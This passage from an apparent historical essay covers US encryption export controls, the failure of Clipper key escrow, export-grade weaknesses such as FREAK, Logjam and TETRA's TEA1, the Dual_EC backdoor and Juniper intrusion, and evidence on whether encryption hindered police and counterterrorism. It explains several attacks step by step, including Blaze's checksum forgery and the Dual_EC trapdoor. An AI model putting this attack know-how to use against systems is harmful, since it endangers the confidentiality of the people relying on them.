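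Lack of interest also makes the effect of the controls hard to measure. Few people abroad used encryption, but few Americans did either, although they could legally buy any cipher. The Council thought the controls and indifference to security were probably both responsible. The controls also changed what American companies sold at home, so the United States isn't a clean comparison. Microsoft, for example, shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. Americans could install a stronger one, but the Council expected many would not. The FBI told the committee that export controls "may well have slowed the speed, proliferation, and volume" of encryption sales in the United States.

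American businesses were also exposed overseas. The committee heard of one case in which intruders apparently copied papers and computer files at a multinational company's support offices in China. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the export rules hindered this because the site was Chinese-owned.

The evidence that Americans got weaker products is much stronger than any estimate of the sales their companies lost. The Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. The low estimate, several hundred million dollars a year, covered only security products, while the high one, tens of billions, covered everything that might include encryption. Companies had an interest in large figures and could rarely prove that a customer had gone elsewhere because of encryption.

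### The case for delay

The controls could have been useful to the NSA even though PGP was freely available. Stewart Baker, the agency's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin that the NSA expected criminals and terrorists to write their own encryption programs and small developers to make mistakes it could exploit. It was much more worried about large companies, which could put well-made encryption into products that everyone used. On this view, the controls worked as long as the encryption in those companies' products stayed weak.

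Weak defaults could help the government even against a target who used a good cipher. When few people encrypt their messages, an encrypted one suggests that the sender has something to hide. *It Came From Planet Clipper*, an article on the escrow dispute, points out that once encryption is routine, important messages are harder to pick out from ordinary ones, and it is harder to learn anything from the pattern of communications. The licensing process also helped the government, because companies had to show it how their products worked, while foreign competitors did not.

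The strongest case for the controls is therefore that they preserved access to the communications of smaller states and less careful targets for some years, while the agencies prepared for widespread encryption. The National Research Council accepted that the controls had helped American intelligence, so it rejected ending them immediately, though it expected the benefit to decline.

Nobody outside the government can say how large the benefit was. There is no public list of the messages the NSA read because a target had a weak product, or of what the government did with them. The committee included people who understood the agency's position, among them Ann Caracristi, a retired deputy director of the NSA (Nextgov, *NRC report urges shift in info security policies*, 1996). Its cleared members thought the policy debate did not depend on secret details, but that view is not an estimate of the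 intelligence's value.

Inman's later view weakens the case. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that after the academic breakthroughs, foreigners encrypted less of their traffic than the NSA had predicted, and that national security suffered less than he had feared. He attributed this to a lack of demand outside governments, which suggests that the agency might have kept much of its access without the controls. He also said he would now want to know how quickly companies could get encryption to protect their secrets, and cited the theft of F-35 fighter jet designs.

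### Why key escrow failed

Key escrow was supposed to avoid this trade-off by giving the public strong encryption and the government a copy of the keys. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could cheat the Clipper system. Each encrypted message came with a 128-bit field containing the chip's serial number, a 16-bit checksum and the message's key, in a form only the government could unlock. The receiving chip used the checksum to test whether the field was genuine and refused to decrypt the message if the test failed.

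A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a field of random bits passes about once in that many attempts. Blaze generated random fields on a prototype card until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. The sender could then use the government's strong cipher while giving investigators a field that contained no usable key. The wait was too long for a telephone call, but not for e-mail or a stored file.

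Foley describes this discovery as the last nail in Clipper's coffin. Jarvis and Martin doubt that it made key escrow as a whole fail. The government was still promoting escrow three years later, and none of their interviewees named Blaze's work as the main cause of its failure. Both accounts can be right, since a flaw in one chip could hurt that chip without discrediting other ways of storing keys. A longer checksum would also have made this attack much harder.

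Jarvis and Martin argue that the main cause was industry's fear of losing foreign customers, who would have little reason to trust a product if the American government could get its keys. Microsoft and the encryption company RSA Data Security led the lobbying. In October 1996 the government offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. Eleven companies formed an alliance to work on it, and membership later passed fifty, but it is unclear how many meant to deliver it. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA Data Security, joined the alliance and then attacked key recovery in the *New York Times*.

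The escrow plan also needed other governments to cooperate, and most would not. France supported it, while Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland objected on civil liberties grounds. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse escrow, and the European Commission explicitly rejected it. American companies could then argue that escrow would shut them out of markets their rivals could enter.

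This explanation is persuasive, but it rests partly on what a few people remembered more than 20 years later. One of them, Richard George of the NSA, thought court rulings and public anger over privacy had mattered more. Nobody established the industry's claim that foreign customers would have refused escrowed products, and Baker said nobody looked at it closely. He suggested a company could have sold such products in Turkey with the keys held there, subject to Turkish court orders. The history is therefore better evidence that escrow was politically unworkable than that it was technically impossible.

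### How export-grade encryption survived

Weak encryption remained in use long after the government stopped requiring it. In the 1990s, American rules allowed easy export of mass-market software with 40-bit ciphers if the RSA keys that protected the exchange of cipher keys were no longer than 512 bits. A browser and a website had to agree on a cipher before exchanging private data, and either might be running an export edition, so programmers included weak options in the standard both followed.

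RSA keys need to be much longer than ordinary cipher keys because an attacker does not have to try every possible key. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find the primes can work out the private key. Researchers first publicly did this for a 512-bit number in 1999, using hundreds of computers over several months. By 2015 it took about seven and a half hours on rented computers and cost about $100.

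In March 2015, researchers from the French institute INRIA, Microsoft and the Spanish institute IMDEA disclosed an attack called FREAK. It worked as follows:

1. A browser asked a website for a secure connection with modern encryption. An attacker on the network altered the request so that it asked for export-grade RSA.
2. The website, which still supported the old option, sent a 512-bit key and signed it with its genuine long-term key.
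3. Because of a programming error, the browser accepted the short key although it had not asked for one.
4. The attacker factored the key, recovered the secret that the browser sent with it, and could then read or change the traffic.

Many servers each kept the same export key until they were restarted, so an attacker could factor a server's key once and use it against many visitors. The error affected Apple's Safari and the browser on many Android phones. Early scans found that more than a third of websites with browser-trusted certificates offered the export option.

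Two months later, a larger team disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie and Hellman's method for agreeing on a key. This time the fault was in the standard itself. The website signed its part of the exchange, but the signature did not cover the choice between normal and export strength, so an attacker could make the website use a 512-bit prime while the browser treated the connection as normal strength.

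Most of the work of breaking such an exchange depends only on the prime, so it can be done once for all the websites that share it. After about a week of calculations for a single prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. About 8 per cent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable, and 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers used the same prime.

Researchers demonstrated both attacks, but there is little public evidence that criminals used either. The export rules were only part of the cause. A 2006 revision of the standard had banned the export options, but companies kept supporting older versions so that old software would still work. Repealing the export rules didn't remove the products built to comply with them, and the National Research Council had observed in 1996 that organizations find it hard to replace software that their other systems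 depend on.

Vermeer links the same practice to a flaw in TETRA, a radio standard used by emergency services and other organizations in many countries. In 2023 the Dutch security company Midnight Blue disclosed that TEA1, one of TETRA's ciphers, internally reduced its 80-bit key to 32 bits. That left about 4.3 billion possibilities, which an ordinary laptop could search in under a minute. TETRA is a European standard, so its history illustrates the danger of export limits in general, not just American ones.

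Buyers of a 40-bit browser could find out that it was weak, but TETRA's designers kept the TEA1 cipher secret, so its users had no easy way to learn that most of the key did nothing. The researchers called this a backdoor, while the standards body said that export rules had determined the cipher's strength. Both descriptions fit, because an export limit hidden from buyers has much the same effect as a backdoor.

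### The dangers of built-in access

Export limits make encryption easier to break for anyone with enough computing power. Built-in access is meant for one party, such as the police or an intelligence agency, and becomes dangerous when someone else takes it over or the authorized party abuses it. Clipper was never used widely enough to test this danger, but later systems with built-in access were.

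Dual_EC is a method for generating the random numbers that computers use to make keys. The US standards institute approved it in 2006. It uses two published points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step the generator holds a secret number *s*. It releases most of a number derived from *sQ* as its random output, and derives its next secret number from *sP*. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible.

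Whoever chooses the points can, however, arrange that *P* = *eQ* for some number *e* and keep *e* secret. That person sees the output, tries about 65,000 possibilities for the missing part, and so finds *sQ*. Multiplying it by *e* gives

*e* × *sQ* = *s* × *eQ* = *sP*

This is what an attacker needs to calculate the generator's next secret number, and from it all later output. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out the possibility in 2007. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness, though the newspaper did not publish the documents. According to Jarvis and Martin, RSA's software library used Dual_EC by default, even though the company had led the campaign against escrow in the 1990s.

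In 2012 an intruder secretly altered the Dual_EC generator in firewall software made by Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment. Juniper had used its own value of *Q*, and the intruder replaced it with a different one. Juniper had also meant to pass the output through a second generator for safety, but a programming error bypassed that step. Anyone who knew the *e* that matched the new *Q* could therefore decrypt private connections that passed through the firewalls. Juniper announced that it had found unauthorized code in the software in December 2015, about three years after the change.

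Dual_EC's design was already dangerous, so the intruder could take it over by changing one number instead of designing a new weakness. But someone who could alter Juniper's software might have done serious damage without Dual_EC. The unauthorized code also included a master password that let an outsider log in to the firewalls as an administrator.

Telephone networks have a more open form of built-in access. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires American phone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024 US officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of these companies. The hackers stole customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information about court-ordered surveillance.

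The intrusion shows that wiretap systems can attract foreign spies, who may use them to learn whom the police are watching. Public accounts mostly describe ordinary security failures, such as network equipment that companies had not updated, so the intrusion does not establish that the 1994 law let the hackers in. End-to-end encryption would have protected the content of the calls and messages, but not the records of who contacted whom.

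Export controls did not directly cause any of this, and removing them may even have encouraged some of it. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the NSA may have put more effort into covert access because it had lost the public fight over encryption. If so, anyone who blames the export controls for FREAK and Logjam should also count Dual_EC, at least in part, as a result of how the government responded to their removal.

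## Forecasts of lost police evidence and what the records show

In *Encryption*, his 1997 testimony to a Senate committee, FBI director Louis Freeh warned that the widespread use of strong encryption without key recovery (previously called key escrow) "ultimately will devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism." He wanted Congress to legislate for key recovery. It never did, and phones now come with the kind of encryption he warned about.

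Freeh's warning is too vague to test as worded, because he did not say how much damage he meant by "devastate" or how long he meant by "ultimately". It also combines two claims. He expected police to encounter more and more data that they had legal authority to access but could not read, a problem officials later called "going dark". He also expected serious crimes to go unsolved or unprevented as a result. He could be right about the first and wrong about the second if police found their evidence elsewhere.

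### The evidence in 1997

Freeh's own numbers were small. Encryption had frustrated five of the FBI's court-authorized intercepts in 1995 and 12 in 1996. Over three years, computer cases involving encryption or password protection had risen from 20 to 140, or from 2 to 7 per cent of all cases with electronic evidence. Some of these cases involved files encrypted with 128-bit PGP, but the count also included files behind ordinary passwords, which examiners could often get past.

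That autumn a Senate subcommittee heard from Dorothy Denning, a Georgetown computer scientist who had long backed the government's position, and William Baugh, an executive at a defence contractor. Denning and Baugh (1997), in *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, described a survey they had begun in February. They e-mailed a questionnaire to an association of high-tech crime investigators and to an intelligence mailing list, and some recipients passed it on. They also asked the FBI for cases and talked informally to police contacts in several countries. The sample was not random, and investigators with a memorable encryption case were probably the most likely to reply. Denning and Baugh also had no access to classified cases.

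The FBI's computer forensics team estimated that it had encountered encryption in 5 or 6 per cent of about 2,000 cases in 1996. Denning and Baugh applied the 5 per cent figure to their estimate of all such cases in the United States and estimated that 250 to 500 a year involved encryption, growing by 50 to 100 per cent annually. At 50 per cent growth, 250 cases in 1996 would have become about 14,000 by 2006. At 100 per cent, 500 would have become more than 500,000. No agency published a count of the same cases, so the forecast has not been tested directly.

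Encryption had not stopped most of the investigations they heard about. Suspects handed over the key, or the police found it on a disk, guessed the password or exploited a weakness elsewhere in the system. A company that sold recovery software reported getting into 80 to 85 per cent of files protected by common commercial programs. In other cases investigators used printed copies, witnesses or hidden microphones. In two of Freeh's four examples, the spy Aldrich Ames and a plot against American airliners, the authorities had read the files. Encryption had derailed a few investigations, including two into the theft of intellectual property and one into counterfeiting. Even when the police succeeded, getting past the encryption could delay a case by months or years, and a few cases cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

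The results partly changed Denning's mind. The journalist Simson Garfinkel (1997) reported in *Encryption expert revises views* that people had expected her to call for tighter restrictions. Instead, she stopped advocating controls and told him she no longer had a position on what the government should do. Her testimony still described a potentially serious threat. She and Baugh recommended that agencies record what happened in each case, including whether the investigation succeeded despite the encryption.

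They also predicted that the effect on policing would depend on what companies built into popular products, because many criminals would use whatever was already installed. That prediction has held up well. Most investigators they spoke to had not yet seen large criminal organizations use much encryption.

### Wiretaps that met encryption

Congress required prosecutors to report whether encryption had interfered with their wiretaps. In 2000, the first year of reporting, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted 22 wiretaps on which police encountered encryption, and police read the messages in all of them. By 2003 the number had fallen to one, according to an extract posted to a cryptography mailing list. *wiretaps and encryption*, by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2007), noted that there were none in 2006.

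Most export controls had ended before those years, but police did not lose access to wiretapped communications as predicted. In *The Effect of Encryption on Lawful Access to Communications and Data*, a study for a Washington think tank, Lewis, Zheng and Carter (2017) attributed this to encryption being difficult and expensive to use at the time, and to products that let someone other than the user recover the data.

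Wiretaps that police could not read first appeared in the 2012 figures. The numbers reported since then, up to the *Wiretap Report 2025*, have changed so much that older conclusions no longer hold.

| Year | Wiretaps authorized | Met encryption | Left unread | Unread as share of all taps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1,190 | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| 2012 | 3,395 | 67 | 4 | 0.1% |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 | 0.3% |
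| 2017 | 3,813 | 159 | 134 | 3.5% |
| 2019 | 3,225 | 464 | 438 | 13.6% |
| 2020 | 2,377 | 398 | 383 | 16.1% |
| 2023 | 2,101 | 472 | 425 | 20.2% |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 | 533 | 23.2% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 28.0% |

The reports list 192 unread taps for 2018, 332 for 2021 and 441 for 2022. Among taps that encountered encryption, the share in which police could read the messages fell from 94 per cent in 2012 to 7 per cent in 2025.

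The sharpest early rise in wiretaps that encountered encryption came in 2016, when there were 125, according to Code and Dagger's *5 Things You (Probably) Didn't Know About Wiretaps*. That April, WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption by default for more than a billion people. The timing fits Denning and Baugh's forecast about built-in encryption. But fewer than one in ten American internet users had WhatsApp, so the app cannot explain the whole rise.

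Critics of the FBI had relied heavily on the earlier figures. Motherboard's *Data Shows Little Evidence for FBI's Concerns About Criminals Going Dark* noted that encryption had defeated only four of 3,554 taps in 2014, and The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) reported that fewer taps encountered encryption the following year. Both articles described the available data accurately. Lewis and colleagues also relied on data from those years when they judged the problem manageable, though they added that the police feared it could quickly get worse, as it later did for wiretaps.

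### Why the wiretap figures are a poor measure of harm

The count leaves out wiretaps that police never requested. The Washington Times (2016) reported that when the low 2015 figures came out, an FBI spokesman replied that agents could tell when they would meet encryption and "do not waste their time on fruitless endeavors." This is plausible, because a wiretap application takes a lot of work, and an investigator has little reason to write one if they know the suspect uses an app whose messages police can't read. The reports also exclude foreign intelligence surveillance.

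Missing reports lower the count further. Prosecutors record whether a tap encountered encryption, but they sent no report for 329 of the taps that judges authorized in 2025. Excluding those taps raises the unread share from 28 to about 35 per cent. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2017* was missing 1,353 reports, so part of the apparent growth since then may come from better reporting.

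The number of authorized taps fell by 58 per cent between 2015 and 2025, as one would expect if encryption had led agents to give up on them. But the Administrative Office attributed part of the 2025 fall to other causes, namely the Drug Enforcement Administration having cleared a backlog the year before, government shutdowns, and changed priorities at another agency. No published figure shows how much each cause contributed.

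A tap can also be useful even if police cannot read every message. A suspect's ordinary calls and texts may come through while messages in an encrypted app do not, and the reports count such a tap as one that could not be decrypted. Prosecutors reported about four arrests for each tap they accounted for in both 2017 and 2025. The taps that police still seek therefore seem as productive as before, although this could be because police stopped seeking taps they expected to yield nothing.

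### Locked phones

Encrypted phones pose a different problem, because police may have the phone and a warrant but not the passcode. In April 2016 Amy Hess, an FBI official, testified that about 30 per cent of the more than 3,000 phones the bureau had seized in six months were locked. She said the bureau could get nothing from 13 per cent of the locked phones, which comes to about 120.

The FBI soon cited a far larger number. In January 2018 its director, Christopher Wray, said the bureau had failed to open 7,775 devices in a year, each tied to a specific suspect, victim or threat (ABA Journal, *FBI overestimated the number of encrypted phones*). Four months later the bureau admitted that the number was wrong. According to a statement reported by WLRN (2018), it had adopted a new method in April 2016 that drew on three databases, and programming errors had made it count many phones more than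 once. Meyer (2018), citing the *Washington Post*, put the true figure between 1,000 and 2,000 in *The FBI Said Phone Encryption Was Stymying It in Almost 8,000 Cases*. The Justice Department then replaced the number in a published speech by the attorney general with two asterisks and a footnote, according to Techdirt's *DOJ, FBI Issuing Corrections To Statements, Testimony Containing Bogus Uncracked Device Numbers* (2018).

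The FBI had exaggerated the problem by a factor of four to eight while asking for a change in the law. But even 1,000 phones a year is well above the rate Hess described in 2016, so access had probably got worse. Local figures also suggest a real obstacle. Lewis and colleagues found that over two years the Manhattan district attorney's office could not open 423 of the phones it seized, about 34 per cent, in cases that included murders and sex crimes.

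None of these tallies shows how many investigations failed. Denning and Baugh had asked for that data in 1997, but Hess conceded in 2015 that "we've done a really bad job collecting empirical data," as The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015) reported.

### Encryption and convictions

The best evidence on results comes from the Netherlands, where district courts publish many of their judgments in serious criminal cases. In *Going dark?*, Hartel and van Wegberg (2021) searched judgments from 2015 to 2020 and compared three groups of defendants. One group had used PGP phones, expensive handsets that specialist firms sold for secret messaging. Another had used WhatsApp. The third, a comparison group, had used neither but had faced police methods such as taps or phone searches.

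| Group | Verdicts | Convicted |
|---|---|---|
| PGP phone | 425 | 93.4% |
| WhatsApp | 427 | 94.8% |
| Neither | 430 | 91.9% |

The differences in conviction rates are small enough to be due to chance. PGP users were, if anything, slightly more likely to be convicted than people who used neither PGP nor WhatsApp, even though they had paid for secrecy and more than half of them faced drug charges. The police did have to work harder, using taps, phone searches or location data in 80 per cent of the PGP cases and 60 per cent of the WhatsApp ones.

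This finding contradicts a strong version of Freeh's warning, in which encryption leaves the courts unable to convict. It can't rule out a weaker version, in which encryption ruins some investigations before they reach court. Prosecutors normally drop a case when they lack evidence, so those investigations would usually be missing from these tables. Hartel and van Wegberg asked the Dutch forensic institute for figures on such cases and learned that none were public.

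They also searched the PGP investigations for accomplices whom the police had never identified, and found some in 61 per cent of the 196 investigations. These accomplices were no rarer where the police had obtained data from a phone or a secure-phone company, so the test provides no evidence that unreadable messages kept them hidden. Large drug networks may have unidentified members with or without encryption.

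### Child-abuse investigations

The evidence for Freeh's warning is strongest in child sexual abuse cases. In 1997, a senator raised the case of an 11-year-old boy who had died by suicide after a man molested him. Investigators thought the boy's electronic organizer might identify the man, but they could not decrypt it, and the case had stalled for more than a year and a half. Denning and Baugh also found that in most cases involving paedophiles, the suspects knew enough to install PGP, at a time when organized criminals mostly did not.

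American cases involving child sexual abuse images multiplied about 15 times between 1995 and 2006, before unrecoverable encryption was widely available, so encryption did not cause the main growth in this crime. Lewis and colleagues attribute the increase mostly to the internet, which made the images easy to share. They also point out that some of the difficulty in investigating these cases has causes other than encryption. Kik, a messaging app that predators were known to use, had no end-to-end encryption, but it kept so little data that a warrant produced almost nothing.

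End-to-end encryption removes a source of evidence that matters more in child sexual abuse cases than in other crimes. Many of these investigations begin with a report from a technology company rather than from a victim. The company computes a digital fingerprint of each picture that users send and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. When it finds a match, it reports the account to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes the report to the police. A company that cannot see the pictures cannot make this comparison on its servers. An investigation may then never begin, and counts of failed wiretaps or locked phones will not include it.

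Meta began to make end-to-end encryption the default on Facebook Messenger in December 2023. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 36.2 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Much of the fall came from a new practice of bundling related reports. But even counted separately, the incidents reported in 2024 numbered 29.2 million, fewer than the 2023 total, and the centre named encryption as one cause of the decline.

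The drop of seven million incidents is not a count of unsolved crimes, because companies often report the same picture many times as people share it. Meta found in 2020 that over 90 per cent of what it reported was the same as, or closely resembled, earlier material. Meta had an interest in that finding. An old picture can also still lead the police to someone who is abusing a child now, and nobody has published an estimate of how many such people the missing reports would have exposed. Even so, this is the clearest case of default encryption removing leads that the police could not easily replace.

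### How the police adapted

For most other crimes, investigators had more alternatives than Freeh expected. A phone that sends only encrypted messages still connects to nearby masts, and the telephone company can tell the police which ones. In one Dutch case, these records showed that two suspects' phones had travelled together from Eindhoven to Amsterdam, where the police stopped both men at a traffic check. Location data is one kind of metadata. Another kind, records of who contacted whom, can reveal the structure of a group even when the police cannot read its messages.

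Companies could also hand over readable copies of much of what people wrote. A Harvard study argued in February 2016 that most people still used services without end-to-end encryption, according to the news report *Encryption fears for law enforcement overblown* (2016). WhatsApp's switch to end-to-end encryption two months later weakened that point. But readable copies often survive, because many people back up their phones to a company's servers in a form the company can open. In *End-to-End Encryption and “Going Dark”*, Bruce Schneier (2026) posted the abstract of a law article that calls the years from about 2010 to 2015 a "golden age of surveillance". The article argues that the golden age continues, and that end-to-end encryption blocks the police less often than people assume.

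When no copy exists, the police can try to break into the device. With a judge's permission, Dutch officers may install software that records a suspect's passcode as the suspect types it. They hacked suspects' systems eight times in 2019, soon after a new law allowed it. In the United States, the FBI paid a specialist company more than $1 million to open one iPhone after the San Bernardino shooting.

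Police got their largest results by taking over whole networks. EncroChat sold secure phones to about 60,000 people, many of them criminals. In 2020 French and Dutch police got into the system and copied messages for months. Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported in 2023 that the operation had led to 6,558 arrests and sentences totalling 7,134 years. In 2021 Belgian, Dutch and French police read messages from Sky ECC, a larger rival. Hartel and van Wegberg mention an allegation that officers had posed as resellers and supplied handsets with a backdoor. In 2024 a Brussels court convicted more than 100 people in a drug case based on messages from the two services.

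The FBI went further with Anom and secretly ran the service itself. Its software attached a key to every message so investigators could decrypt a copy, much as the Clipper chip would have done for ordinary telephones. The customers did not know this, and nearly all of them had bought the phone for crime. By the time the police ended the operation in June 2021, they had collected 27 million messages, and they announced more than 800 arrests. Freeh's idea of giving the police a key worked, but in a product aimed at criminals rather than one everybody had to use.

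### Whether these methods are enough

Officials reply that such methods are slow, expensive and reach too few cases. The last objection is wrong for the takeovers, since a single operation exposed tens of thousands of people. But those operations depended on criminals gathering on a small service where the police could reasonably suspect most users. Billions of people use WhatsApp, and no court in a democracy is likely to let the police copy everyone's messages to find the offenders. As criminals move to ordinary apps, investigators have to hack one phone at a time, using software flaws that manufacturers try to fix.

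The European Commission set out the official case in a June 2025 plan for police access to data. It said that about 85 per cent of criminal investigations rely on electronic evidence and that requests to service providers had tripled between 2017 and 2022. The Commission proposed a further plan on encryption for 2026 and stronger decryption tools for Europol from 2030. Its figures show how much the police depend on digital evidence, but they don't measure how much the police have lost. The rise in requests suggests that providers still had useful data to hand over.

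American cost figures are weak evidence of how much encryption has hindered police. The average wiretap cost $74,718 in 2017 and $92,963 in 2025, according to the court report published in 2026, an increase smaller than inflation. These figures cover installing and monitoring wiretaps, but not the hacking, phone searches and undercover work that police use instead. They may also be unreliable. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2023* gives an average of $1.7 million, because one county in New York reported spending $4.5 billion.

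The burden probably falls more heavily on small police forces. A national agency pursuing a drug cartel can pay to take over an encrypted network or buy an expensive software flaw. Lewis and colleagues found that the police often lacked the skill to collect and analyse newer kinds of data, and they recommended regional laboratories that local forces could share. A small force with a locked phone and a single victim gains little from the EncroChat arrests unless it gets access to such help.

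## Terrorism, lost intelligence and ransomware after liberalization

Failed wiretaps and locked phones mostly concern ordinary crime. The larger dangers officials warned about were that terrorists would plan mass killings in secret and that intelligence agencies would lose track of hostile states. Less attention went at the time to the danger that criminals could encrypt other people's data and sell them the key.

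Encryption helps a terrorist attack succeed only if it hides something that the authorities would otherwise have read in time. Several of the cases that officials cited in the 1990s posed a different problem, because they involved files that police seized after an attack or an arrest.

### Two plots before liberalization

The attack that came closest to killing on a catastrophic scale took place five years before most export controls ended. On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released the nerve gas sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing 12 people and injuring about 5,500. The sarin was poorly made, and the sect had only a crude way to spread it. Experts cited in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) thought that tens of thousands could have died without those failings.

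Aum had encrypted its computer records with RSA, so the export controls had not stopped it from getting public-key encryption. After the attack, police found the key on a floppy disk. According to *Hiding Crimes in Cyberspace* (Denning and Baugh, 1999), the files contained plans to use weapons of mass destruction in Japan and the United States.

The Japanese police had missed much plainer signs. Relatives of recruits had complained of kidnappings since 1989. In June 1994 sarin killed seven people in the city of Matsumoto, and two weeks later a strange smell spread from the sect's compound. The sect refused to let the police in, and they did not pursue the matter. In January 1995 an outside analyst, Kyle Olson, suggested that Matsumoto had been a terrorist rehearsal for an attack on the Tokyo subway. Encryption would have mattered if the police had seized the sect's computers that winter and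 failed to find the key, but they had not yet raided the sect.

The other case was the plot against American airliners that FBI director Louis Freeh cited in 1997. Ramzi Yousef, who had organized the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, was mixing chemicals in a Manila flat in January 1995 when a fire started, and police recovered his laptop. The FBI's Dale Watson told a Senate subcommittee that investigators had uncovered the plot's details by decrypting files on the laptop, but also listed the case among those in which encryption was frustrating the police (Watson (1998), in *Foreign Terrorists in America*).

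Both statements were partly right. *Encrypted files in terror case* (1996), a reposted news report from Yousef's trial, mentioned that the police could not decipher part of the files. But Denning and Baugh found much of the same information in unencrypted documents, and thought prosecutors could have convicted Yousef without the encrypted files. The more serious risk was delay, because Yousef remained free for another month. The fire exposed the plot, and the police had not been reading his messages before it.

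### The attacks of September 2001

The hijackers who killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001 could have legally downloaded strong encryption for free. As far as investigators could tell, they did not use it. The FBI found hundreds of their e-mails from the weeks before the attacks, some sent from public libraries, and could read them all, according to Telepolis' *How the terror trail went unseen*. Newspapers had reported that al-Qaeda hid messages inside pornographic pictures. University of Michigan researchers searched two million images for hidden messages and found none.

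The 9/11 plotters relied on simple code words. The official 9/11 Commission report of 2004 describes messages in which they posed as students discussing their subjects. "Architecture" meant the World Trade Center, "arts" the Pentagon and "law" the Capitol. Key escrow would not have helped the authorities with these messages, because they were already readable and nobody had picked them out.

American agencies did have leads. In late 1999 the NSA analysed communications that pointed to two of the future hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi. The CIA then learned that Mihdhar had an American visa and that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but neither man went on the watchlist until 24 August 2001. The FBI gave the search for Mihdhar to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and allowed him 30 days. Confusion about the rules on sharing intelligence kept more experienced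 agents off the search. The 9/11 Commission concluded that a better search might have found the two men, who were using their real names, though it would have needed luck. Detaining them could have derailed the plot.

Encryption played no known part in the September 2001 attacks, though investigators can't prove that no encrypted message existed. This is the clearest of the major cases because the plotters' accounts under interrogation, which are not fully reliable on their own, describe the same methods as the recovered e-mails.

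### Encryption by al-Qaeda and Islamic State

Interception kept working for years after liberalization. *How Terrorists Use Encryption* (Graham, 2016) reports that it helped stop a plot to bomb transatlantic flights in 2006 and another to bomb New York in 2009. Press reports of such successes pushed al-Qaeda towards encryption. In 2007 the group released its own program, Mujahideen Secrets, which Graham describes as a friendlier front end for PGP, so its developers did not need to invent a cipher.

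Rajib Karim, a British Airways employee in Newcastle, came closer to what officials had feared. In 2009 and 2010 he discussed attacks on aviation with Anwar al-Awlaki, an al-Qaeda cleric in Yemen. Karim encrypted each message in a spreadsheet, pasted the result into a password-protected document, encrypted that again with a compression program and uploaded it to a file-hosting site. As far as is publicly known, no agency read these messages as they were sent, but the police still arrested him. He had left the spreadsheet with his codes on his computer, and the police used it over several months to decipher his stored messages, which helped convict him in 2011.

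By the time Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria, began directing attacks in the West, its recruits could install a phone app instead. Junaid Hussain, a British member in Syria, used the encrypted app Surespot to send bomb-making advice to sympathizers. On the morning of 3 May 2015, he or another overseas contact exchanged 109 encrypted messages with one of two gunmen who then opened fire outside an exhibition of cartoons of Muhammad in Garland, Texas. Police killed both gunmen. The FBI's director, James Comey, told senators that the bureau had no idea what the messages contained.

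Garland is the strongest American example of encryption hiding communication just before an attack. It is still unclear what reading the messages would have changed. The FBI had investigated the gunman years earlier, and it warned the local police about him a few hours before the shooting. Even without encryption, agents would have had to intercept the messages, recognize their importance and act within a morning.

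Other recruits made less use of their training. In 2015 Islamic State taught Reda Hame, a Frenchman, to hide messages in encrypted files and exchange them through file-sharing sites. After his arrest he told interrogators that he had forgotten the passwords and the names of the sites. Agencies could also reach users through encrypted apps. British agents reportedly located Hussain by sending him a link through Surespot, and a drone strike killed him in August 2015. Graham thinks the agents probably hacked Hussain's phone rather than breaking the app's encryption.

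### Paris, November 2015

Islamic State attackers killed 130 people in Paris on 13 November 2015. A month later, four unnamed officials said investigators believed the men had communicated through WhatsApp and Telegram, but did not say when, how often or for what purpose, according to The Washington Post's *Paris attack planners used encrypted apps, investigators believe* (2015). Officials also told CNN that the content of the messages might never be known, The Washington Times (2015) reported.

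The physical evidence is thin. Outside the Bataclan concert hall, police found a Samsung phone on which Telegram had been installed seven hours before the attack. The French police documents that Graham cites mention no messages recovered from the app. According to press reports that Schneier quotes in *Paris Terrorists Used Double ROT-13 Encryption*, the same phone apparently held an ordinary text message announcing the start of the attack. The attackers also used new prepaid phones, some activated minutes beforehand, and took phones from their victims. In *Burner phones, not encryption, kept Paris terrorists off the authorities’ radar*, Moody (2016) credited mainly this careful use of phones with keeping them hidden.

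An empty phone is ambiguous, since its owner may have deleted encrypted messages, deleted ordinary ones or sent none. The title of emptywheel's *For Counterterrorism Experts, Absence of Evidence Equals Encryption* (2016) mocks the habit of assuming encryption. But the article also quotes evidence that supports the officials: the authorities had intercepted calls and unencrypted messages from operatives whom Islamic State sent to Europe in 2014 and early 2015. The Paris team had evidently learned from this, and later evidence indicated that the network behind the attack had used encrypted messaging to stay in extensive contact with commanders in Syria. Encryption therefore probably concealed part of the planning.

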